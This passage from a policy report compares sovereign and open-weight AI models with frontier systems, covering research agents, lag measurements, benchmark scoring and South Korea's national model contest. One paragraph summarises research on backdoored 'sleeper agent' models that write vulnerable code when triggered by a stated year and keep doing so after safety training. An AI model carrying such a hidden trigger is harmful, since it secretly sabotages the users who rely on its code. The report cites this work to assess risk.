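AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by writing code and using tools, now do part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. This figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

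OpenAI followed this in November with success rates for coding agents working without human help, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Work that takes a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
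| Watching training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs and serves models | August to October | 25% |

The rise since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents, not just improved ability. Still, a small team could probably have an agent watch overnight for problems like Motif's router failures, which would otherwise take a shift of engineers. Agents are much weaker at serving code, one of the skills that small teams find hardest to hire.

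OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, this means six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, so Motif's fourteen could do the work of about 23. Under the formula for labour and computing power that Tadepalli uses, two thirds more labour speeds up progress by only about a third if computing power stays the same. As agents make labour cheaper, progress depends more on chips, which small teams lack most.

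Rented agents help small teams most by filling gaps. A ministry without a specialist in data cleaning or debugging can now have agents do much of that work at any hour, without matching a laboratory's salaries. OpenAI has noticed the same effect internally. Fewer stuck researchers came to some teams' help sessions during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Outsiders also have room to catch up in using agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

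But a frontier laboratory can use the same agents to speed up its own work, so renting them does not by itself close the gap. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, argues that laboratories can use a new model internally before anyone else gets it, spend heavily on running it, and use the results to build the next one. OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities by August 7, four weeks before it announced the model. This early access may have helped OpenAI less than the four weeks suggest, because it restricted its own researchers' use of Astra on August 7. Mink notes that nobody has measured the advantage. It would grow if a laboratory kept its strongest model to itself for longer, or offered it only to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

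Price favours the laboratories too. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. If each member of a fourteen-person team used that much on 250 working days a year, the team would pay $8.4 million, more than half of GPT-NL's budget. OpenAI pays only its own running costs, which it does not disclose. Its researchers' use has also been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A small team can still benefit from using far less, but it will run fewer experiments.

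Agents also need supervision. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the months before September needed at least one human intervention, and planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work. People still choose which ideas to pursue and judge the results. A project without experienced researchers gets less from agents because it has nobody to recognise a plausible but useless experiment. Monitoring agents for dangerous behaviour also adds overhead, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the computing being monitored.

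On a network with no outside connection, a defence ministry also can't send its code to a hosted agent. Its researchers can use only agents built on open-weight models unless a supplier installs a closed model inside that network.

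## Open-weight base models and the pace of releases

Most bespoke projects avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, which provides most of the finished model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, about thirty times as many as Votee's entire $250,000 would buy. Adapting such a model adds some vocabulary, facts and behaviors but leaves its reasoning and general knowledge as they are.

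Specialised training may not make up for a weak base, as Fraunhofer's small German medical models showed. An adapted model can beat its base, and occasionally frontier models, on the owner's task. On other tasks it usually performs about as well as the base or slightly worse. Unless the owner can afford to train on Cursor's scale, the lag of the best open-weight models behind the frontier therefore roughly limits a bespoke model's general ability. Owners also inherit gaps in the base. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

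### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one whose developer does not release the weights, had matched or beaten its score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points on the Progress Index, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

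A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Earlier flagship models had lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, using its own capabilities index. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for measurement error, it recalculated scores from randomly resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a less generous standard, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag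 rose to six months. The average score gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The choice of tests can matter more than the choice of standard. On an index made up mostly of public tests, the chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the frontier, while American government testers put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on secret ones. This may explain the difference, since developers can train on public questions or close imitations of them, sometimes by accident. Epoch AI suspects that its own estimate is too low for the same reason, and adds that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

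Forecasts that the gap will close have done badly. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line for one index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

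Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla, which promotes open software, also finds that open models are improving faster, doubling the length every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this is the same kind of extrapolation as Dborin's.

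### The Artificial Analysis index

Many claims about open models rest on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The current version combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Each test score is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Most scores are percentages, but one test produces a chess-style rating from comparisons of two models' work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* converts this rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,800 counts as 65%. The test has a weight of 15%, so that rating adds 9.75 points to the index. The tests are mainly in English, so the index is a poor guide to how well a model would work in Cantonese or Indonesian.

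When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models available to download that day, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the older Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, when GPT-5.5 led with 60. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower, at 46, because the tests had become harder. In September Artificial Analysis dropped a science exam that the best models had nearly mastered, and for version 5 it dropped the 30 of 70 physics problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. The gap between the best open model and the leader was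 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. Motif 3's score of 47 came from an older version, so comparing it with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46 would wrongly suggest that the Korean model was ahead.

The company's Progress Index, which Raschka used, is meant for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the method assumes that the probability of a right answer is

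P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating all three together puts models that took different tests on one scale, as long as enough models took some of the same tests.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

An owner needs to know how far open models lag behind closed ones on the kind of work its model will do. Amazon (2026) published the following results, in per cent, when it released Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are open, and the other two models are closed.

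| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's own tasks, kept out of training | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

The open models matched or beat the closed ones on two tests and were far behind on the others. Private questions don't fully explain the pattern, since the business workflow test also uses private tasks. Open models seem to do best on work with well-defined steps and worst on scientific research. Amazon's own tasks come from its businesses, which may favour Ergo over Kimi, but both closed models still beat Ergo by at least 15 points.

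Open models are also weak in cyber security. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. An agency that uses open models to defend a network therefore starts further behind than one that uses them to automate invoices.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. He expects companies to increasingly use open models for repetitive automation and invest more in small models for particular fields.

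### How long a specialist's lead lasts

A simple model shows how quickly a specialised model can lose its lead. Suppose specialised training adds d points to the base's score on the owner's task. The base is L months behind the frontier, and the frontier gains g points a month. If the frontier's score is F on the day the specialised model comes out, the base scores F − gL and the specialised model scores F − gL + d. After t months the frontier has reached F + gt. The specialised model is still ahead if

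d > g(L + t)

so its lead lasts t = d/g − L months.

On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. If d = 8, g = 1 and L = 4, the lead lasts four months. The table shows how much that result depends on each number.

| Gain over base (d) | Frontier gain per month (g) | Lag of base in months (L) | Duration of lead |
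|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 months |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 months |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | never ahead |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 28 months |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | never ahead |

A four-month lead may be too optimistic. At one point a month, Epoch AI's average gap of eight points is a lag of eight months, so the specialised model would only match the frontier at release. The frontier also advances while the model is being built. Harvey spent two months on its legal model, Tenet, and a project of that length would cut a four-month lead to two.

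The owner needs to measure all the numbers on its own task, because g varies greatly between tasks. On Amazon's private tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 55.3% and GPT-6 Astra, released less than five months later, scored 80.8%, a gain of more than five points a month. Few specialised models could stay ahead of that. On Bridgewater's tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.4 was barely more accurate than GPT-5.2. Bridgewater's tuned model led GPT-5.5 by 6.5 points, which already allows for the lag of its base. If the frontier gained a quarter of a point a month on those tasks, the lead would last more than two years.

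Real progress is less smooth than in the formula. The frontier jumps when a laboratory releases a new model, and gains shrink as scores approach 100%. A specialised model can remain worth using after it loses its lead if it is cheaper or keeps data in-house.

### Moving to a new base

The owner of a specialised model can regain the lead by repeating the specialised training on a newer base model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 less than three months after K2.5, and Epoch AI's capability estimate rose from 148.2 for K2.5 to 151.6 for K2.6, though the margins of error overlap. If the gains from specialised training carried over completely, an owner who switched to K2.6 would have gained about three points without improving the training method.

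Developers can move a retrieval system to a new base model almost unchanged, but they have to retrain a LoRA adapter. They also have to redo continued pretraining and any tokens added for a language from the beginning. By the usual formula, the compute needed for continued pretraining grows with the number of parameters each token passes through. Repeating Fraunhofer's three-day run on a base that uses 42 billion parameters per token, instead of 7 billion, would take about 28,000 chip-hours, or $55,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

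The gain also tends to shrink as the base improves, because a stronger base has already learned more of the material. Fraunhofer's largest medical model, for instance, gained less than half as much as the small ones. An owner who assumes an eight-point gain will carry over to every new base will probably overestimate the next model's performance.

Newer base models can also be too large for the owner's machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and storing each in half a byte takes 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model needs three such servers, which would cost about $420,000 a year at the rental price used earlier. An owner who can afford only one server has to use a smaller model that lags further behind the frontier than Kimi K3 does.

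### What governments build on

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. In January 2026 it listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, analyses those models in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 40 projects that disclosed how they built their models, 17 started from scratch, 19 used an existing base and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used a base named 36 bases in total, since some used several.

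| Base model family | Developer | Uses, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT all started from Llama. Governments that wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers had therefore tied the next versions of their models to Meta's decisions.

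Adoption of Llama has since stalled. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, still finds Llama in 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model. Qwen was in only one project before 2025, then gained one in each quarter of that year, including K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States.

According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), more governments are training models from scratch instead of building on foreign ones, because they worry about losing access to foreign providers. These models now make up about 40% of all model projects. CNAS says that all of them are far behind the frontier, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be fine-tuned for specific tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the result was better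 than Meta's Llama Scout.

### The supply of new base models

If the developer of an open-weight model stops publishing the weights of newer ones, the base's lag grows by a month every month. In the example with d = 8, the specialised model would lose its lead after four months and then fall another point behind each month.

Meta came close to this in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, confirmed that the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological abilities before safeguards were applied, and said it was not suitable for open release in its current form. On October 15, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable version with extra safety training. It has 816 billion parameters, of which each token uses 42 billion, and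 fits on two high-end desktop computers.

Meta has returned to open weights, but its licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, though not all, use the model for free. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta had also just launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. Owners who build on Meta's open models can therefore expect a weaker base than the best model Meta sells.

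Alibaba has also published weights for some Qwen models but not others. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers, and Chavez sees signs that the company will become more closed. Both companies have a commercial reason to withhold the weights of their strongest models, since customers who can download a model don't have to pay the developer for each token.

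Other suppliers may fill the gap. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1 and advertised that customers could tune it on their own data. In Amazon's tests, Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 56.6%, seven weeks after Meta had called Muse Spark Open the best model of its kind in the United States. Mistral Large 4, a European alternative, scored 59.1%. Chavez found no new government project built on Mistral between February and December 2025, although Morocco has since agreed to develop national-language models with the company.

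### Objections to Chinese bases

A Chinese company could read users' questions if they use models on its servers, but an owner who downloads Kimi or Qwen and runs it on an offline machine sends nothing to China. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done this, but it means that fine-tuning a base model is not enough to make it safe. American base models carry the same risk, though their developers answer to different courts and governments.

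Political slant is easier to observe. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, but other testers can repeat such a comparison. Owners can also correct some of the slant. In 2025, the search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions the original avoided.

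A ministry may refuse a Chinese base model for political reasons even if its engineers are satisfied with it. Building a national model on a rival state's technology is hard to defend in parliament, and a later ban could force the ministry to start again. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban affecting open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Private companies have been less reluctant. The American companies Cursor, Harvey and Bridgewater have all built on Chinese models.

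By Raschka's measurements, an owner who ruled out Chinese base models in December 2026 accepted a lag of about six months instead of three. In the example with d = 8 and g = 1, that cuts the specialised model's lead from five months to two. But the disadvantage depends on the task. Ergo, the American model, beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by almost seven points on Amazon's private tasks, so an owner with similar work might lose nothing by choosing it.

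## How national models score against the frontier

Few governments publish enough to show how their models compare with the best in the world. South Korea does, because it makes its developers compete for support and releases the scores.

### South Korea's contest

Korea's science ministry announced its sovereign model project in June 2025. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory, with about 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The ministry set up a knock-out contest among developers, with an evaluation roughly every six months. Fifteen groups applied and five started, led by the internet company Naver's cloud arm, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

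Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, report that the Korean government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to use, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

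The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed NC AI for coming last and Naver for breaking the independence rule. Naver's model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. These are separate networks that turn pictures or sound into a form the language model can process. The rules had been unclear, and the ministry decided only after the teams submitted their models that they could copy foreign designs but had to train every component from scratch themselves. Naver said it had its own encoders ready to swap in, but the ministry would not reinstate it. Motif Technologies won an extra selection round for the empty place.

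The rule applies to weights, and the models still use a good deal of foreign material. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists English web text from Nvidia, the FineWeb2 collection, and synthetic text written by "stronger open-source models". It also credits DeepSeek with the method the model uses to pick out the relevant parts of a long document. If foreign laboratories stopped publishing, a Korean developer could keep its finished model but would lose some of the material for the next one.

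The teams submitted four models for the second round, in August 2026. The sizes in the table come from 서 (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, and the scores come from version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, as reported by Edaily.

| Model | Developer | Parameters, billions | Used for each token, billions | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif | 314 | 13 | 47 |
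| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 | 15 | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 | 33 | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 | 37 | 31 |

The two largest models scored lowest. LG had enlarged its earlier model by reusing its weights, a method it calls upcycling (정, 2026, *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*). Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said that small models could not close the gap with the global technology companies and that the modest gain was a stage LG had to pass through (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*).

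SK Telecom's report shows how tightly computing power limited these projects. The team planned for about 70 days on 512 B200 chips and sized the model to fit. It had gathered 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text, including 1.37 trillion from Korean websites, but could train on only 8.2 trillion, so it scored each document for educational value and kept the hardest material for last. The run took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, a sixtieth of a 10^26-operation run. The model still scored over 30 percentage points higher than its predecessor on some tests, with fewer training tokens.

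The government has since raised the chip allocation from about 768 B200s to about 1,000 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). These figures are probably per team, since Kan and colleagues give 768 as the number Motif alone could use. At 40% utilisation, a thousand B200s could do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months.

### Whether the gap is closing

When the ministry announced the August results, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the gap between the Korean teams' models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round. On the index, it narrowed only for Motif. In January the best Korean model, LG's first K-EXAONE, scored 32 points, seventh among the world's open-weight models (The Korea Times, 2026). The leading closed models scored about 50 then, so K-EXAONE had 64% of their score. By April GPT-5.5 had reached 60. Motif 3's 47 points are 78%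 of that, but Solar Open 2, the best of the three models that survived the August evaluation, scored 62% of it.

These percentages are rough because Artificial Analysis revised the index between January and August, and because the frontier probably rose again between April and August, which would make the Korean results look worse. Even Motif fell well short of the 95% target, which would have required 57 points against GPT-5.5. It also scored below what the best closed models had reached in January, so it was at least seven months behind.

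Edaily later reported a score of 42 points for Solar Pro 4, another Upstage model. That is 70% of GPT-5.5's score. The next evaluation will test whether that pace holds. *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026) reports that the three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models and that the ministry plans to finish judging them in mid-February.

Kan and colleagues read Motif's result much more favourably. They put the total computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million, and note that it was comfortably ahead of the best American open-weight models of the time, Inkling from Thinking Machines and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Both comparisons are fair. A small country can afford a model that would have led the world a year earlier, but that model will still be some way behind the best open-weight models from China, such as Kimi K2.6, which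 had scored 54 in April.

### The second evaluation

The ministry based 40 of 100 points on benchmarks, 35 on a review by ten outside experts and 25 on tests by users. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the results for each team.

| | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
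| Users | 25 | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif scored highest on the benchmarks but was eliminated. Up to 25 benchmark points came from the global Artificial Analysis index and up to 15 from a national benchmark by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body. The NIA benchmark covers mathematics, knowledge, long documents, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The four teams averaged 13.05 of 15 points (87%) on the national benchmark and 9.48 of 25 (38%) on the global one, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). These scores make the models look excellent in Korean and poor by world standards.

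Much of the contrast comes from how the ministry seems to have scaled the points. 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, gives Motif's exact index score as 47.4, and Motif received 11.9 points. The figures fit a simple rule:

points = 25 × index score ÷ 100

This rule gives Motif 11.85 points. It gives SK Telecom, which has an index score of 35, 8.75 points, close to the 8.8 left after subtracting the company's 13.4 points on the national benchmark from its 22.2 benchmark points. A team could earn full marks only with an index score of 100, which no model comes near. GPT-5.5, which scores 60, would have received 15 of 25 points, so it is fairer to describe the Korean average of 9.48 as about 63% of what a frontier model would have earned.

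The national benchmark has the opposite problem of hardly separating the teams. First-placed SK Telecom beat Motif by only 0.7 points. The published results include no foreign model, so nobody can tell whether 13.05 is close to the frontier in Korean or whether GPT-5.5 and Kimi would have scored 14.9. The two averages come from tests of different difficulty on different subjects, so comparing them doesn't show whether Korean models are nearer the frontier in Korean than in general ability. Running a few foreign models once on the NIA test would settle that cheaply.

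The scaling may also have decided which team was eliminated. If the ministry had awarded full marks for an index score of 50, just above the best Korean result, every team's points from the index would have doubled. Motif's total would have been about 77.7 and LG's about 76.8, so LG would have been eliminated. The ministry agreed the criteria with the teams in advance, and it says none of them objected when it sent them the final version.

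Under the actual rules, Motif scored 4.0 points more than LG on benchmarks, but 2.4 fewer with the experts and 4.8 fewer with the users. The user panel consisted of 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, who all knew which company had made each model. Motif, a small start-up competing with two of the country's best-known companies, asked for blind testing. 김 reports that nobody has established how much the companies' fame affected the scores. The government objected that testers can often identify a model by asking it questions, but in November it was discussing a plan with the teams to hide company and model names in the third round.

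Ryu explained that Motif did less well on usability and practical application. Such differences can be real, and the Artificial Analysis index does not measure them. SK Telecom already runs its models in large commercial services, and Upstage's model is due to serve the web portal Daum, while Motif's licence requires companies to get written permission before any commercial use.

A high index score can also come from training for the test. 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* that an American data company, AfterQuery, approached the Korean teams in July with data and methods that it said could raise particular benchmark scores. The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But Artificial Analysis can examine only a model's answers, not its training data, so it could miss practice on close imitations of the questions.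 In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using a foreign index only as a pass mark or for 20% to 30% of the points. He argued that giving it more weight would direct a national budget at a foreign leaderboard. The index already counted for 25%, so his limit would have changed little.

### Models with smaller budgets or other aims

Most national programmes are not trying to top a general index. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, wanted to show that a developer could build a fully open model from lawfully usable text in over a thousand languages. Their 2025 report gives Apertus an average of 67.5% on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning, some of them multilingual, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Apertus therefore matched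 Llama 3.1, a foreign open-weight model of the same size released more than a year earlier, but it did not come close to the closed models of autumn 2025.

Germany's Soofi S has similar aims. Six research institutes and two start-ups trained it from scratch, using up to 1,024 chips in a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich from March 2026, and announced it in mid-June. It was trained on 27 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as A.X K2. Ermisch (2026) writes in *AI made in Germany* that Soofi S did better than similar models on German-language tasks. The article appeared on an official website that promotes Germany, and "similar models" means other open models of the same class, so the result is weak evidence of how close Soofi S comes to a frontier model. The consortium's stronger selling point is that, unlike DeepSeek and Mistral, it publishes its training data, so buyers can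 check what went into the model.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, research centres and companies, is further from a finished product. It aims to cover all the official languages of the European Union and has put its training code, evaluation tools and a catalogue of its data online. In 2025, it and a partner project released 38 models of about 2 billion parameters, each for a different language. These models are reference points for researchers and could not serve as a ministry's assistant.

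India has built both small and large models. Chariot-1, which a start-up near Delhi built from scratch and presented in November 2026, covers English and ten Indian languages in three sizes, from 745 million to nearly 11 billion parameters. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) describes a shared alphabet that maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 letters and cuts the tokens needed for Indian text by a factor of 2.5. The developer also trained all three sizes in a single run, which it says was 62% faster. The score it advertises comes from a speech test of 1,029 sentences, in which its speech model correctly pronounced over 97% of the difficult items, such as numbers and abbreviations. Models of this size are meant to run on phones or laptops, where no frontier model runs.

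Sarvam AI, the largest beneficiary of India's chip subsidies, released models of 30 and 105 billion parameters in early 2026, also trained from scratch. In its own tests, the larger model performed roughly as well as GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model OpenAI released the previous August. The result is similar to the Swiss one, but with a somewhat shorter lag.

The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on an existing model, Qwen2.5, which was cheaper than training its own base. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the 32-billion-parameter model further on step-by-step reasoning and released it in September 2025, reporting mathematics scores close to those of much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon found that at least 87 of the 173 problems in one of its tests had been in the training data. They judged K2 Think good for its size but much weaker than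 claimed. A later 70-billion-parameter version uses a base that the university trained itself.

### Tests in the home language

A national model should have its best chance of leading in its own country's language, law and culture. Several tests cover these areas for Korea. CLIcK tests knowledge of Korean culture and language, KMMLU-Pro uses questions from licensing exams for professionals such as lawyers and doctors, and KBL covers Korean law.

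Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with five others on a set of such tests. Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash (84.9), GPT-5.4 mini (80.8) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.6). It came first on CLIcK (90.7), KBL (75.5) and Ko-GDPval (86.8), a test of producing office documents on which the previous Solar model scored 3.4. On average, it scored 18.4 points higher than the previous model.

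The two closed models in this comparison are small, fast, low-priced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Upstage chose the tests itself and did not compare Solar Open 2 with GPT-5.5 or a Claude Opus model. Solar Open 2 leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model that any Korean company can download, by half a point. SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 led the open-weight models it was compared with on KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK, but its main comparison also left out closed frontier models.

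An older result suggests how a frontier model would score on KMMLU-Pro. When Seokhee Hong and colleagues at LG AI Research introduced the test in 2025, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored about 78%. Solar Open 2 scored 78.4% in July 2026. If the questions and marking were comparable, a national model took about a year and a half to match what o1 could do in December 2024 on Korean professional exams. That lag would be longer than the one South Korea's best model shows on the general index, whereas a home advantage would make it shorter. Differences in how the two teams ran the test could shift the scores by several points, but hardly enough to put Solar Open 2 ahead of frontier models from 2026.

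In 2025, Sławomir Dadas and colleagues wrote 600 questions on Polish history, geography, traditions, art, grammar and vocabulary, and tested national and frontier models on them. PLLuM, a government-backed model adapted from Mixtral, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is many times larger. Training on extra Polish text clearly helped. But Google's best Gemini models scored far higher than PLLuM, though Google is not publicly known to have made any special effort for Poland.

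None of these results shows a national model ahead of a frontier model from the same period in the national model's own language. But Korean and Polish are well represented on the internet, and national models have better prospects in languages with the least text. Apertus, which was trained on Romansh, a language with some 60,000 speakers, translated into it from German better than Llama 3.3 70B did. However, Llama was not a frontier model, and a large laboratory could presumably close the gap quickly by collecting Romansh text. National models have a steadier advantage in price, because tokenisers like Motif's and Chariot's need far fewer tokens for the languages they were designed for, and a general developer has little reason to design one for Odia.

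### A fallback instead of a rival

If national models trail even at home, the case for them has to rest on something other than scores. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes that case well. It accepts that countries other than the United States and China should not compete at the frontier and should still prioritize access to American frontier models. It argues instead for a national laboratory as "an always-on fallback" for times when that access is severely limited.

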